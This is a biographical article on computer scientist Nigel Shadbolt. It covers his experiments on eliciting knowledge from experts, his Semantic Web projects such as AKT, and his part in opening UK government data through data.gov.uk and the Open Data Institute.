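# Nigel Shadbolt: a career from knowledge engineering to open data and Oxford

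## Training in psychology and AI, and the study of experts at Nottingham

Sir Nigel Shadbolt (born 1956) is a British computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI), the Web and open data, which anyone may access, use and share. He is Executive Chair of the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit company in London that he founded in 2012 with Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web. According to the ODI's notice for a webinar on 25 November 2026, *Sir Nigel Shadbolt in conversation*, he also chairs AI@Oxford Research, is a visiting professor of AI at Southampton, and has been a member since 2025 of the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. He was still Principal of Jesus College, Oxford, when the University of Oxford announced his AI@Oxford Research post in *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford Research* (2025).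 He has since left the college, though many online biographies still list him as Principal.

### Newcastle and Edinburgh

Shadbolt grew up in Ashford-in-the-Water, a village in the Peak District, where his father was the local policeman. Most of what follows about his early life comes from his own recollections in an interview, Archives of IT's *Sir Nigel Shadbolt* (2017). He read a lot of science fiction as a boy, saw *2001: A Space Odyssey* at eleven or twelve, and came away wondering what one would have to know to build a machine that could play chess or understand language. He took science A levels but chose philosophy and psychology at Newcastle University because he wanted to find out whether anyone could mechanise the mind. He graduated with first-class honours in 1978.

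His teachers there included Geoffrey and Mary Midgley, a married couple with contrasting concerns. Geoffrey, a logician, asked how far programs could account for language and other human abilities. Mary, a well-known moral philosopher, distrusted science that pressed on without asking what it was for or whether it had left out part of human experience. Shadbolt credits her with making him think about limits and about when research needs an ethical code. He returned to that question in a 2024 book on AI and ethics. As a student, he wrote his final-year dissertation on the prospects for artificial intelligence.

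Shadbolt went to Edinburgh for his doctorate, though he could have gone to Sussex to study the neural basis of vision in living animals. By his account, Edinburgh then had the only department of artificial intelligence in Europe. He joined a doctoral programme called the School of Epistemics, which drew on AI, linguistics, psychology and philosophy. Students spent their first year learning how each discipline would approach the question of how the mind works, and many settled on a topic late. Shadbolt considered building computer models of how young children acquire skills before he chose to study conversation.

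Shadbolt arrived at a bad time for British AI. Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician, had reviewed British work on AI and robotics in 1973 and judged its prospects bleak, and Shadbolt recalls a real possibility in 1978 that the Edinburgh department would close. Staff fought to keep it open, but he credits its survival to competition with Japan. In the early 1980s the Japanese government began to treat AI as a route to economic advantage, and Western governments, afraid of falling behind, funded programmes of their own. Britain set up the Alvey Programme, and European money followed through a scheme called ESPRIT. Both later paid for Shadbolt's experiments.

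His thesis, *Constituting reference in natural language* (1984), concerned a puzzle about names. Replacing one name with another for the same thing usually doesn't change whether a sentence is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* gives "Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly" as an exception. Superman is Clark Kent, but Lois does not know it, and most people would deny that she believes Clark Kent can fly. Philosophers call such contexts referentially opaque.

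In *Constituting reference in natural language*, Shadbolt argued against the view in formal semantics that reference is a fixed relation between an expression and an object, regardless of what the people talking know. He argued that logicians ran into paradoxes because they used the scope of logical operators to describe several different phenomena. He proposed that speakers and listeners build mental models as they go, and that how an act of referring works depends most on the state of the person building the model. He then tried the idea on recorded conversations from a task in which participants began with unequal knowledge of the objects they were discussing. Their choice of words depended on what they believed about the objects, what they believed their partners believed, and how they were dividing up their effort. An interview between an expert and someone who knows nothing of the expert's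 field involves a similar imbalance of knowledge, and Shadbolt studied such interviews for the next fifteen years.

Shadbolt joined Nottingham's Department of Psychology in 1983, according to Jesus College, Oxford. In the interview, he says he moved there with his thesis unwritten, expecting to need a few months, and handed it in "a year and a bit" later. Sources date the thesis to either 1984 or 1986, but the library record gives 1984, which fits his account.

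### Why experts cannot simply be asked

At Nottingham, Shadbolt was a lecturer in cognitive science and set up an AI research group among psychologists. The group taught joint degrees in psychology and AI, and some psychology undergraduates were surprised to find themselves in programming lectures. He also built simple robot simulations of ants with his colleague Barbara Webb. The head of department, Ian Howarth, persuaded Allan Standen, who had made his money in construction, to support the work. Standen's gift paid first for Shadbolt's promotion to Reader and then, in 1992, for a chair. Shadbolt became Allan Standen Professor of Intelligent Systems at about 36.

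The group worked mainly on expert systems, programs that solve problems in a narrow field using knowledge taken from human experts and written down as rules or structured facts. This approach was a reaction against earlier AI, in which researchers such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had looked for one general strategy for any human task. In the 1970s Edward Feigenbaum and others argued that experts do well because they know a great deal about one subject. On this view, building an expert system requires collecting what experts know. Knowledge engineering is the work of specifying, building and maintaining systems that use explicitly recorded knowledge. It includes knowledge elicitation, which means getting knowledge from experts through interviews, sorting tasks and similar techniques.

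This turned out to be the slow and expensive part. Shadbolt explained why in *Eliciting Expertise*, a later handbook chapter, drawing on the psychology of memory and reasoning. Some knowledge never took the form of words, so a specialist who recognises a pattern may be unable to describe it. Other knowledge began as explicit rules, but years of practice made it automatic, and the expert now experiences a complicated judgement as a hunch. Asked to explain a decision, such experts say that it was obviously right or, often, give a spurious account of how they reached it, even when the decision was good. People also remember best in the setting where they learned, so an expert in an interview room may be unable to recall things that come readily at work. Even experienced physicians estimate probabilities badly in their own specialities, which is a problem for anyone writing a rule of the form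 "if these symptoms, then this disease with probability X".

Nottingham's experiments compared four techniques in particular.

In a structured interview, the elicitor plans the session and keeps to a fixed set of questions. The expert first outlines the task in about ten minutes, and the elicitor then probes each rule that has come up. Asking "Why would you do that?" turns an assertion into a rule, and asking "When would you do that?" shows how general the rule is. When asked why he looked at the grain size of a rock, one geologist replied that coarse crystals mean the rock cooled slowly, deep underground. The elicitor could immediately write down the rule that if the grain size is large, the rock is plutonic.

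Protocol analysis means recording an expert at work on a real problem, usually while thinking aloud, and then searching the transcript for rules and procedures. It captures things that interviews miss, but the transcripts are dense and each covers a single case. Talking can also make the expert perform worse, just as drivers do when they consciously attend to gear, speed and engine revs. A geologist in one of Shadbolt's transcripts identifies a specimen as Shap granite almost at once, saying that everybody has seen Shap granite, and only afterwards works through its quartz and biotite. An elicitor who turned those later remarks into rules might well record a procedure that the geologist had not used.

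In a card sort, the elicitor writes the concepts of a field on cards and asks the expert to sort them into piles and name the piles. The expert then shuffles the cards and sorts them again on a different basis, continuing until they run out of distinctions. In laddering, the expert and elicitor draw a hierarchy together. The elicitor asks "Can you give examples of this?" to move down, asks "What have these got in common?" to move up, and asks for alternatives to move sideways.

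Shadbolt called interviews and protocol analysis natural techniques, because experts already talk about their work and do it, and he called card sorts and laddering contrived. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) divided the techniques slightly differently, into analysis of experts' usual tasks, interviews, and contrived tasks that reveal reasoning without necessarily asking about it. Contrived tasks are attractive because an expert who cannot say how she tells two things apart can still put them in different piles.

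The following example is cut down from one in *Eliciting Expertise*, in which an expert sorted 18 igneous rocks in seven different ways. It keeps four of the rocks and three of the sorts. "Intrusive" rock cooled below ground and "extrusive" rock at the surface; olivine is a green mineral.

| Rock | Sort 1: grain size | Sort 2: origin | Sort 3: contains olivine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | coarse | intrusive | never |
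| Gabbro | coarse | intrusive | possibly |
| Basalt | fine | extrusive | possibly |
| Andesite | fine | extrusive | never |

Reading along each row gives a rule, for instance:

- IF the grain is coarse AND the origin is intrusive AND the rock never contains olivine, THEN it is granite.
- IF the grain is fine AND the origin is extrusive AND the rock possibly contains olivine, THEN it is basalt.

The condition about origin is redundant here, because every coarse rock in the table is intrusive and every fine one extrusive, so the engineer can remove it. Four rules with two conditions each then separate the four rocks. The granite rule fails if a fifth card, diorite, is added, because the expert also placed diorite with the coarse, intrusive rocks that never contain olivine. To repair the rule, the engineer has to add a sort on quartz, which the expert thought granite always contains and diorite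 may contain. The rules are reliable only for the rocks used to make them. Even with all 18 rocks and all seven sorts, the expert put dunite, lherzolite and peridotite in the same pile every time, so no rule drawn from that session could tell them apart.

### Putting the techniques to the test

Knowledge engineers in the 1980s mostly chose their techniques by habit. Shadbolt worked with psychologists, who ran experiments instead.

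Shadbolt was on the team behind *Comparing knowledge elicitation techniques* (Schweickert, Burton and colleagues, 1987), which tested three ways of drawing out an expert's knowledge of the lighting that factories use to inspect products for faults. The techniques were a structured interview, a card sort and a version of twenty questions, in which the expert works out a hidden problem by asking for information. The interview and the twenty questions produced about the same number of rules, and the card sort produced fewer. When the team posted the agreed rules back to the expert, she accepted similar proportions from all three. Shadbolt later also concluded from the study that an expert's opinion of a technique is no guide to its worth. Experts tend to feel they are doing badly at sorting cards even when the yield is good.

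The best known of the comparisons came three years later. Burton, Shadbolt and colleagues (1990), in *The efficacy of knowledge elicitation techniques*, tested structured interview, protocol analysis, card sort and laddering in two classification domains, with eight experts in each. The domains were archaeological: one set of experts worked on Stone Age flint artefacts and the other on pottery. A retrospective by Shadbolt, O'Hara and Crow (1999), in *The experimental evaluation of knowledge acquisition techniques and methods*, fills in the procedure. Each expert used one natural technique and then one contrived technique, which makes four possible pairings. The experimenters rewrote everything the experts produced as IF–THEN rules in plain English, counted the clauses, and divided by the time spent:

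gain per minute = number of clauses ÷ (minutes of elicitation + minutes of transcription and coding)

Protocol analysis was the least efficient of the four techniques, although knowledge engineers used it widely. The contrived techniques did well and tended to bring out knowledge that complemented what the natural ones had produced.

The formula counts coding time as well as session time, so it can score two equally productive sessions differently. With invented figures, suppose two one-hour sessions each yield 60 clauses, but coding takes 20 minutes for a card sort and three hours for a transcript. The card sort scores 0.75 clauses a minute and the transcript 0.25. This is useful to a project manager with a budget, because coding takes up staff time. The measure is a poorer guide to the value of the knowledge, because a clause that nobody could have obtained otherwise counts the same as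 one from a textbook. Protocol analysis eventually captured a large amount of material, some of it hard to get by other means. The measure also leaves out preparation, such as making the cards or learning enough of the subject to run the session.

Burton and colleagues ended with a different sort of experiment, in which they put people who knew nothing about a domain through the elicitation procedure as if they were experts. These people produced plausible knowledge bases using only common sense. This is probably the most uncomfortable result in the series, because the person building an expert system is usually an outsider to the field and judges rules largely by whether they look sensible. If people with no knowledge of the field can produce sensible-looking rules, then the plausibility of a rule base is weak evidence that it contains any expertise.

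The rules can rarely be checked against a body of knowledge already certified as correct. Shadbolt and colleagues pointed out in 1999 that such a gold standard seldom exists because people build expert systems where expertise is scarce. When the subjects are leading archaeologists, nobody is better qualified to mark their work. The Nottingham group had tried using students, whose teachers could supply the standard. In a 1987 study, 32 geology students together covered the domain well, but a single student's session captured only around 30% of it, even though the students made very few mistakes when identifying rocks. It is hard to say whether this figure holds for real experts, since other research had found that novices and advanced students solve physics problems in different ways.

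Small samples were the other weakness. The 1999 paper said that a proper sample would need more than about 20 experts, which is difficult to assemble and expensive to test. Eight experts were spread over four pairings, which leaves two for each if the split was even. Some patterns differed between flint and pottery. The 1990 experiments suggested that showing experts their own rules affected how much they produced, but a 1993 study with 24 subjects found no effect. The group could recruit 75 people by asking about fruit, on which everyone is an expert, but it is not obvious that those results apply to a field like metallurgy. Nearly all the tasks involved identifying, classifying or diagnosing something, so design and planning were almost untested.

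The low efficiency of protocol analysis is better supported than most of these findings, because it recurred across several studies with both students and experts. The case for laddering is also stronger than most. Corbridge, Rugg and colleagues, again including Shadbolt, reported three experiments in *Laddering* (1994). In the first, on metal corrosion, neither practice nor feedback changed the technique's productivity. In the second, on medical diagnosis, laddering was the most productive of four techniques, as it had been in earlier work on classification. The third compared two paper versions with a computer tool. The amount of knowledge varied, but the subjects had no preference among them.

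### Models, a spin-off and the fate of expert systems

By the 1990s knowledge engineers largely described their work as building models rather than extracting facts from an expert's head. The leading method was CommonKADS, a European framework that separates what is true in a field from the way an expert reasons with it. Shadbolt illustrated the separation with rules like those in MYCIN, an early medical expert system. One rule turns a measurement into a finding, such as a temperature above 101 into fever. Another matches findings to a broad diagnosis, so that fever with a low white cell count suggests a gram-negative infection. Further knowledge narrows the diagnosis to a particular organism. The same three steps (abstract, match and refine) could also be used to judge a loan application or look for minerals, so an engineer who recognises the pattern early knows what to ask the expert for.

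As far as his papers show, Shadbolt's role in CommonKADS was to use and evaluate it. His teams used it as their standard for recording knowledge, and in many projects the main product was a structured set of documents, with no program. He and Kieron O'Hara also promoted a competing family of models called GDMs. The elicitation techniques fitted the framework well. Kingston's *Linking Knowledge Acquisition with CommonKADS Knowledge Representation* described ways to transfer the results of card sorts and laddered grids into it semi-automatically.

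The Nottingham group favoured models of this kind but also produced evidence against their usefulness. In a study published in 1995, Shadbolt and two colleagues gave knowledge engineers three hours to turn transcripts of a medical consultation into a knowledge base. Of the 55 who agreed to take part, 29 returned usable work. Eleven of these had no model to guide them, nine had a detailed model of diagnosis, and nine had a simple scheme dividing knowledge into layers. Those with no model identified 75% of the diseases on average, compared with 55% for those with the detailed model and 50% for those with the simple one. They also found 41% of the individual pieces of knowledge, compared with 34% and 28%.

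In 1999, Shadbolt and colleagues discussed several possible explanations for the result. An unfamiliar model may slow people down before it helps, or the groups may have been badly matched, since the one with the simple scheme had fewer people then active in the field. They did not rule out that models can hinder the work, and they regretted that nobody had repeated the experiment. The community's series of shared test problems, Sisyphus, was no substitute for repeating it. When the third round introduced realistic material and explicit scoring, fewer groups took part than in either earlier round. Few laboratories wanted to spend unfunded months on a test that might show their method to be worse than a rival's. Some years later, in *Eliciting Expertise*, Shadbolt still called it a moot point whether these methods made elicitation more efficient.

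At the same time, he was building systems for practical use. He worked with Cambridge Consultants, a technology firm, and recalls deploying systems in defence and finance, and one in brewing. His first spin-off company came out of a collaboration with Nottingham's chemical engineers, supported by a public scheme for moving university ideas into firms. Its software took the flow diagram of a chemical process, which looks rather like a logic diagram, and turned it into a three-dimensional plant design. The American company AspenTech eventually bought it, and Shadbolt said in 2017 that a substantial part of the code was still running in AspenTech's products. The only source for this history is his interview with the Archives of IT.

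Shadbolt thinks hand-built expert systems succeeded and then stopped being noticed. In *Eliciting Expertise* he traced the spelling and grammar checker on his own computer to the technology, and listed systems that detected credit-card fraud, classified radar tracks and interpreted patients' vital signs. In 2017 he said that many systems from the Nottingham years were still in use in revised form. He gave no count and is not neutral, but the examples are ordinary enough to be believable. Companies also used the elicitation techniques to record what their staff knew, and computer scientists used them to help write ontologies, which are formal lists of the kinds of things in a field and the relations between them.

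Expert systems were also limited by their isolation. Engineers in the 1980s and 1990s built each one to work alone, and few asked what might happen if thousands of them could draw on one another. Towards the end of the 1990s, Shadbolt's doctoral students were already trying to place intelligent programs at points across the Web. In 2000 he left Nottingham's psychology department for Southampton, whose department of electronics and computer science had long experience of Web technology.

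## Southampton: making the Web readable by machines

Shadbolt told Archives of IT that after his years among psychologists he wanted a critical mass of engineers around him as well. He found one in computer scientist Wendy Hall's group at Southampton. Part of his Nottingham team came with him, including the philosopher Kieron O'Hara. He also brought the plan for a large project across several universities, which he had expected to run from Nottingham.

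Shadbolt had spent years building programs, each a "system in a box", as he later put it. At Southampton, he asked what programs could do if they treated data scattered across the Web as one distributed store of knowledge. This was difficult because people write web pages for other people. A reader who sees a list of names under a bold heading can usually work out that the heading names a conference and the list gives its speakers. A program has only the text and some instructions about fonts and layout.

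### Statements instead of pages

The Semantic Web is a project to publish data on the Web in forms whose meaning programs can process. Shadbolt and Berners-Lee first worked together on it. Its basic unit is the triple, a statement made of a subject, a relation and an object. The table below expresses an invented conference page as triples and adds a few from an invented database of research grants. EPSRC is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds much of British computer science.

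| Where it comes from | Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference page | Ana Ruiz | gave keynote at | Harbour Workshop |
| Conference page | Ben Cole | spoke at | Harbour Workshop |
| Grants database | Ana Ruiz | works on | Project 17 |
| Grants database | Ben Cole | works on | Project 22 |
| Grants database | Project 17 | funded by | EPSRC |
| Grants database | Project 22 | funded by | a charity |

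Suppose someone asks which speakers at the workshop work on projects funded by EPSRC. Neither source holds the answer alone. The query is itself a set of triples, with question marks where the program has to fill something in:

```
?person    spoke at     Harbour Workshop
?person    works on     ?project
?project   funded by    EPSRC
```

The program looks for values that make all three lines true at once. Ben Cole fits the top line directly. Ana Ruiz fits it only if the program has an ontology which states that giving a keynote is a way of speaking, so that it can infer that she spoke too. The program then finds a project for each of them, discards Project 22 because a charity pays for it, and returns Ana Ruiz.

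The answer also depends on both sources referring to the same Ana Ruiz. In a 2006 talk published by W3C, the Web's standards body, Berners-Lee said to give each thing a Web address as its name and put useful information at that address. Data published this way, so that separate datasets can be joined, is called linked data. If the grants database had used a different address for Ruiz, the query would have returned nobody until someone added a statement that the two addresses refer to the same person.

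Agreeing on the ontology is harder than writing the triples. BCS Oxfordshire's *Web Intelligence* (2006), a report of a talk by Shadbolt, records his point that tags are useful only where people agree on what they mean. His practical example was the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary biologists use to describe what genes do. In slides posted by BCS Oxfordshire, he acknowledged that ontologies need constant maintenance, and that the task for which people build one affects what they put into it, so two ontologies of the same field may not fit together. At Nottingham he had used card sorts and laddering to get at one expert's categories, whereas on the Web, organisations with no previous contact would have to accept the same categories.

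### Advanced Knowledge Technologies

The project he had planned at Nottingham became Advanced Knowledge Technologies (AKT), which he directed from 2000 to 2007. It brought together Southampton, Aberdeen, Edinburgh, Sheffield and the Open University, and some 20 companies and government bodies took part. AKT's *Researchers unite to develop Advanced Knowledge Technologies* (2000) announced about £7 million in EPSRC funding over six years. Shadbolt's slides list a grant of £8.8 million and a team of around 65 investigators and research staff.

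Its best-known product was a website showing who was doing what, and where, in British computer science. A funding council had wanted a quick overview of its field. In *CS AKTive Space*, Shadbolt, Gibbins and colleagues described building the site from university websites, grant databases, publication records and national research assessment results. By the time of the paper, it held around 10 million triples about 800,000 people, places, publications and other items. A user could draw a circle on a map of southern England, choose artificial intelligence, and see the five researchers there with the largest grant totals. If the user picked one of them, a program called Ontocopi identified that person's likely circle of colleagues from shared papers, projects, institutions and topics. The site won the 2003 Semantic Web Challenge, which required entrants to combine real data from several owners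 and use it for something those owners had not intended.

AKT also worked on medicine. In a newsletter, AKT (2002) described a joint project on breast screening, which had examined almost 1.5 million women in 1999–2000. Each diagnosis involves clinicians, specialists in reading mammograms and specialists in tissue samples. The researchers wanted software that would help these experts reach a decision together and record how they did so.

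Reviewers rated the project highly. James Hendler, who chaired the midterm review, said he would have graded it "A", according to *A for AKT* (2003), a news item from KMi, an Open University institute that took part in the project. The final panel gave it 34 points out of 35, according to the University of Southampton's *EnAKTing*, the team's own proposal for a successor. Hendler already favoured the idea of the Semantic Web, having written the 2001 article that popularised it with Berners-Lee and Ora Lassila. The scores are good evidence that specialists thought the research was strong, but weaker evidence that anyone outside the field needed it.

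### A trial with real readers

One AKT study did test whether an ontology helped people in their daily work. Middleton, Shadbolt and De Roure (2004), in *Ontological User Profiling in Recommender Systems*, built a program called Quickstep that suggested research papers to computer scientists. It logged the pages each person browsed, sorted the papers among them into topics overnight, and scored the person's interest in every topic:

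interest in a topic = sum of (value of each event ÷ its age in days)

Quickstep gave 1 point for browsing a paper, 2 for following a recommendation and 10 for marking a topic as interesting, then divided the points by the number of days since the action. Someone who browsed a paper on recommender systems two days ago and marked the topic as interesting five days ago would score 1/2 + 10/5 = 2.5. The ontology listed recommender systems as a branch of software agents, so Quickstep added half the score, 1.25, to the broader topic. It could therefore recommend papers on agents in general to a reader who hadn't looked at any.

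The researchers ran two six-week trials, with 14 people in the first and 24 in the second. In each trial, one group had the ontology and the other had the same sort of topics in a flat list. The ontology groups accepted 7% more of the suggested topics in one trial and 15% more in the other. Both groups opened roughly one in ten of the recommended papers, with a gap of only about one percentage point between them. None of these differences was statistically significant, as the researchers acknowledged. They also counted a topic as accepted if the user made no comment on it, so a user who had stopped paying attention would be counted as accepting every topic.

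They then ran a simulation on the browsing logs of nine people to test whether AKT's records of staff and publications could give a newcomer a useful starting profile. A person's own publications predicted 35% of the topics in the profile that Quickstep had built by week seven, with few wrong guesses. Adding the interests of similar colleagues raised this to 84%, but also raised the error rate to 55%.

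A larger trial, with a successor called Foxtrot, ran for an academic year and covered 260 staff and students. Only 37 used it three times or more. Because the program stored interests as named topics, users could see their profiles as a graph and redraw them, and nine did. They followed between 2% and 5% of their recommendations, compared with about 1% overall. They also relied more on recommendations, as opposed to searching, than other users did, and that difference was statistically significant. People who draw a profile are probably keener to begin with, but a smaller advantage remained when the researchers compared active users by their originally assigned groups.

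Middleton and colleagues wrote in their abstract that ontological inference "is shown to improve user profiling", but their two small trials showed only a trend in that direction. They deserve credit for testing with real users when most researchers in the field tested recommenders on stored data. Shadbolt had been complaining since his time at Nottingham that researchers seldom evaluated knowledge systems that way.

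### Why it had not happened yet

Five years after the 2001 article, the software agents it had promised, which would roam the Web and arrange people's affairs, had yet to appear. In *The Semantic Web Revisited*, Shadbolt, Berners-Lee and Hall (2006) conceded that the idea "remains largely unrealized". Programs that compared prices or bid in auctions were common, but each was hand-built for its task and could do little with data in an unfamiliar form. Some commentators had concluded that the Semantic Web had failed.

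The three replied that agents can flourish only once standards are in place, and that the standards for expressing shared meaning had advanced steadily since 2001. They pointed to scientists who already shared data through ontologies, and compared them with the particle physicists at CERN, who used the Web's protocol before everyone else. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because biologists who pool results about genes want strangers to reuse them, while a shop may not want a program to read its prices and send the customer to a cheaper rival.

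The main objection to the project was that authors had little reason to do the work of marking up their pages, because the benefit goes to whoever searches them. Shadbolt and his co-authors had already made this point bluntly in the recommender paper. They described annotation as requiring "selflessness in authors", predicted that the vast majority of pages would stay unannotated for the foreseeable future, and concluded that the Semantic Web could be only of limited help with searching.

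For the computer science site, the AKT team wrote programs that collected existing data and translated it into triples, instead of waiting for authors to provide them. The team hoped that the data's owners would start supplying triples themselves once the result was useful. This got the site running, but it moved the work to the people who wanted the data. They had to write a separate converter for each source, keep it working when the source changed, and match some of other people's categories to their own by hand. A funded project can manage that for one academic field with a few large public databases, but it is hard to see who would do it for the whole Web.

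Search engines later gave web authors an incentive to make their pages machine-readable. In 2011 Google, Microsoft and Yahoo launched schema.org, a shared vocabulary for marking up pages, and sites that use it can get fuller listings in search results. The Southampton team turned to data owners who had less to lose by sharing. Its proposal for EnAKTing, the successor to AKT, had two test cases, public sector information and transport.

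### Web science and social machines

Shadbolt recalled in 2017 that whenever his group and its partners at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built something for the Semantic Web, its success depended largely on regulation, money and whether people had an incentive to use it. In 2006 he, Berners-Lee, Hall and Daniel Weitzner founded the Web Science Research Initiative; he also counts Hendler as a founder. Web science is the study of the Web as a system of both technology and people, drawing on computing, social science and law.

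The founders argued that the Web had become important enough to be studied in its own right, like the climate. An engineer who has read the Web's protocols may still be unable to predict how a rumour will spread across it. Shadbolt also worried that students could finish three or four years of computer science without studying any behavioural economics, psychology or law. Web science could be seen as a meeting place for existing disciplines more than a new one, and he half agreed. He said that it might not remain separate for ever, and that it gave researchers "permission" to collaborate. From 2011 to 2014 he headed Southampton's Web and Internet Science group, which had about 140 staff, researchers and doctoral students. The university's Web Science Institute has since moved towards AI as well, and WSI (2025) reported that the institute was leading AI@Southampton, a network of the university's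 AI researchers.

EPSRC also funded SOCIAM, a project in which Shadbolt studied social machines, systems where people and computers solve problems together. On Wikipedia, for example, volunteers write and argue over the articles while software keeps every version and helps catch vandalism, and neither could produce the encyclopedia alone. Shadbolt had spent years trying to move knowledge out of people and into programs, so studying systems that kept people involved was a considerable change of approach.

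### Garlik and the spy in the coffee machine

Programs that can gather scattered facts about computer scientists can do the same for anybody, and the company Garlik made a business of this. Tom Ilube and Mike Harris, who had helped set up the online bank Egg, came to Shadbolt with the problem of identity theft, and he supplied researchers and open-source software from AKT. Garlik's product, DataPatrol, searched the Web for customers' personal details and warned them of what it found. It ran on a graph database, which stores facts as a network of connected items, much like the triples above.

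By Shadbolt's own account, Garlik had well over half a million users when Experian, the credit-checking firm, bought it in 2011, about six years after the idea. He also admitted that customers had wanted a slightly different product from the one the researchers first imagined. Garlik is the clearest case from his Southampton years of ordinary people paying for Semantic Web technology, which they used to find out what others could learn about them.

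He and O'Hara wrote about the same worry in *The Spy in the Coffee Machine* (2008). The title alludes to a camera that Cambridge computer scientists had trained on their coffee machine and connected to the Internet. The camera was harmless enough, but it might pick up anyone who stopped there to chat. Shadbolt and O'Hara argued that as computing power grew and devices multiplied, such incidental watching would spread through homes and the devices people carried. Society would then have to weigh needs such as those of the police against the power of a state that could watch everyone.

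Looking back on the book in 2017, Shadbolt said that in his experience young people come to care about privacy as they grow up, in reply to the claim that they do not care about it. He argued more generally that being able to record something about a person does not make it right to use it against them. He had faced the problem on a small scale with Foxtrot, which logged the browsing of 260 colleagues and students for an academic year. The researchers explained the monitoring to everyone beforehand, scrambled the usernames in the logs, and destroyed the key when the trial ended.

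## Opening government data and founding the Open Data Institute

Governments hold a great deal of data that doesn't identify anyone, such as the locations of bus stops and hospitals. This data suited Shadbolt's purposes at Southampton because taxpayers had already paid for it and most departments had no competitors. From about 2006 he worked to get the British government to publish it, first as a researcher and later as an adviser to ministers.

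### What counts as open

Open data needs a licence because someone who can read a table on a website may still have no right to share it or build a product from it. The Open Data Institute, in *Understanding our rights to access data*, places open data at one end of a data spectrum. Closed data, at the other end, stays with whoever holds it. Shared data lies between the two. Particular people or groups may use it for particular purposes, as when a health service lets approved researchers study patient records.

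Personal data can fall anywhere on this scale, because the scale classifies data by who may use it, not by whom it is about. Most personal data is closed or shared, but an MP's voting record is both personal and open.

The crime maps on police.uk come close to revealing personal information. Many crimes have a victim and an address, so the site places each one at a nearby map point instead of its exact location. If the map shows one burglary in March on a lane with ten houses, a stranger learns only that one of the ten was burgled, but a neighbour who saw a police car outside number 4 can work out which. For a violent or sexual offence, that could do the victim real harm. Moving the point further away would protect victims better but make the map less useful to residents.

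Critics of open data call this re-identification, which means combining anonymous data with other information to recover a name. The objection is especially awkward for Shadbolt, because linked data exists to make datasets easy to combine. His answer was that such material should not be open. His slides *data.gov.uk* (Shadbolt, 2010) listed the government's seven public data principles, the last of which promised continued protection for personal, classified and commercially sensitive data. He told Archives of IT in 2017 that open data "isn't about making everything open". This answer deals with medical records, which nobody proposed to publish. It helps less with the crime map, because an official has to guess what the neighbours know and what other datasets may appear later.

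### From a pilot to data.gov.uk

The work began at the Office of Public Sector Information, a little-known part of government that was carrying out a European directive on wider access to public information. Its head, Carol Tullo, and a civil servant, John Sheridan, had heard about AKT and wondered whether its methods could join up data scattered across departments, councils, the health service and Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. Sheridan went to see Shadbolt, and the resulting pilot featured in a report to Parliament in 2007. Shadbolt thinks it might have gone no further without a lunch two years later.

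In spring 2009 Prime Minister Gordon Brown invited Berners-Lee to Chequers and asked how Britain could make the best use of the internet. Berners-Lee told him to put the government's data on the Web, and Brown agreed. According to Prospect's *Mash the state* (2010), Berners-Lee brought Shadbolt to a second meeting about a month later, at 10 Downing Street. Brown announced the project on 10 June in a statement responding to the MPs' expenses scandal. The extract from that statement in *Sneak-peek site open* (2009), a post on the project's official blog, mentions only Berners-Lee, but the post adds that officials had since been working with both men. Shadbolt's slides date both their appointments as information advisers to that June.

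Shadbolt and Berners-Lee moved into an office in Admiralty Arch with a small team of civil servants. They planned to use Berners-Lee's fame to get meetings with cabinet ministers, ask for specific datasets and publish whatever they got. Developers saw an early version of the website, data.gov.uk, in September 2009, and it opened to the public on 21 January 2010. The team had built it quickly from open-source software and put the word "beta" above the royal crest. Shadbolt recalls someone remarking that it looked like six months' work by a couple of PhD students, which he says was the intention.

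He also recalls that the site had about 300 datasets at launch, which is far too low. On launch day, The Register's *UK gov cuts ribbon on public datasets site* (2010) reported the Cabinet Office's figure of more than 2,500. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *Sources of data on data.gov.uk* (2010) counted 2,879 in the catalogue file for 21 January. By 18 March the total was over 3,000, according to the official blog's *New site changes* (2010). Shadbolt may have been thinking of an earlier stage of the project, or may have misremembered 3,000 as 300 after eight years.

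Many of the entries were not new releases. The site was a catalogue of links to files held elsewhere, and about 18% of those in the January count led to the national statistics website and its neighbourhood section. When Jonathan Gray announced the launch on the Foundation's blog, a reader asked how many of the 2,500 datasets the government would have published anyway. The Foundation had supplied the catalogue software, but its staff did not know. Shadbolt acknowledged in his slides that some data had never been available before, while some had existed only as PDFs, under restrictive licences or in places where few people would find it.

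### Persuading departments

The advisers' favourite example of open data predated their appointment. Amelia Zollner, an intern at a think tank, died in 2007 while cycling to work. Nick Pearce, who had run the think tank, later headed Brown's policy unit, and in March 2009 he wondered whether the government could publish its raw data on bicycle accidents. The transport minister, Andrew Adonis, saw no reason not to try. Web users converted the file into a form that mapping software could read, and a developer put the accidents on a Google map. According to Berners-Lee, within 48 hours of the data's publication cyclists could see where accidents had happened along their route.

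Berners-Lee contrasted this with the usual government method of writing requirements, inviting tenders and choosing the lowest bidder. The example also shows why he and Shadbolt kept asking for raw records, since a table of accidents per borough would have been useless for planning a route. But there is no evidence in the story that the map prevented an accident, and accident counts alone don't measure the risk to each cyclist. A hypothetical junction with ten accidents a year and 10,000 cyclists a day would look worse on the map than one with two accidents a year and 500 cyclists a day, but it would be safer for each rider.

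Departments gave many reasons for refusing to release data. Berners-Lee called this attitude "data-hugging", and Shadbolt's slides listed their worries. Officials feared that people would misinterpret the data or find mistakes in it, that publishing would disrupt their work, and that they would have to buy new computer systems. Some said they had already released the data, but this was only partly true. Others could not easily say what they held, because no rule required them to keep a register. *Concerns about opening up data, and responses which have proved effective*, by Gutteridge and Dutton, records similar objections from the universities of Southampton and Oxford, including "Terrorists might use the data" and "It's not very interesting".

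openDemocracy's *Uncovering truth* had a good answer to the worry about mistakes. It called the worry a self-fulfilling prophecy, because nobody presses a department to correct figures that nobody can see, so the figures stay too inaccurate to publish. On confidentiality, the advisers' side argued that public data was usually anonymous already or that statisticians could make it so, which was rather optimistic for data like the crime maps. Shadbolt's general reply was to reverse the burden of proof by asking why a department should not publish data that a citizen could get through a Freedom of Information request.

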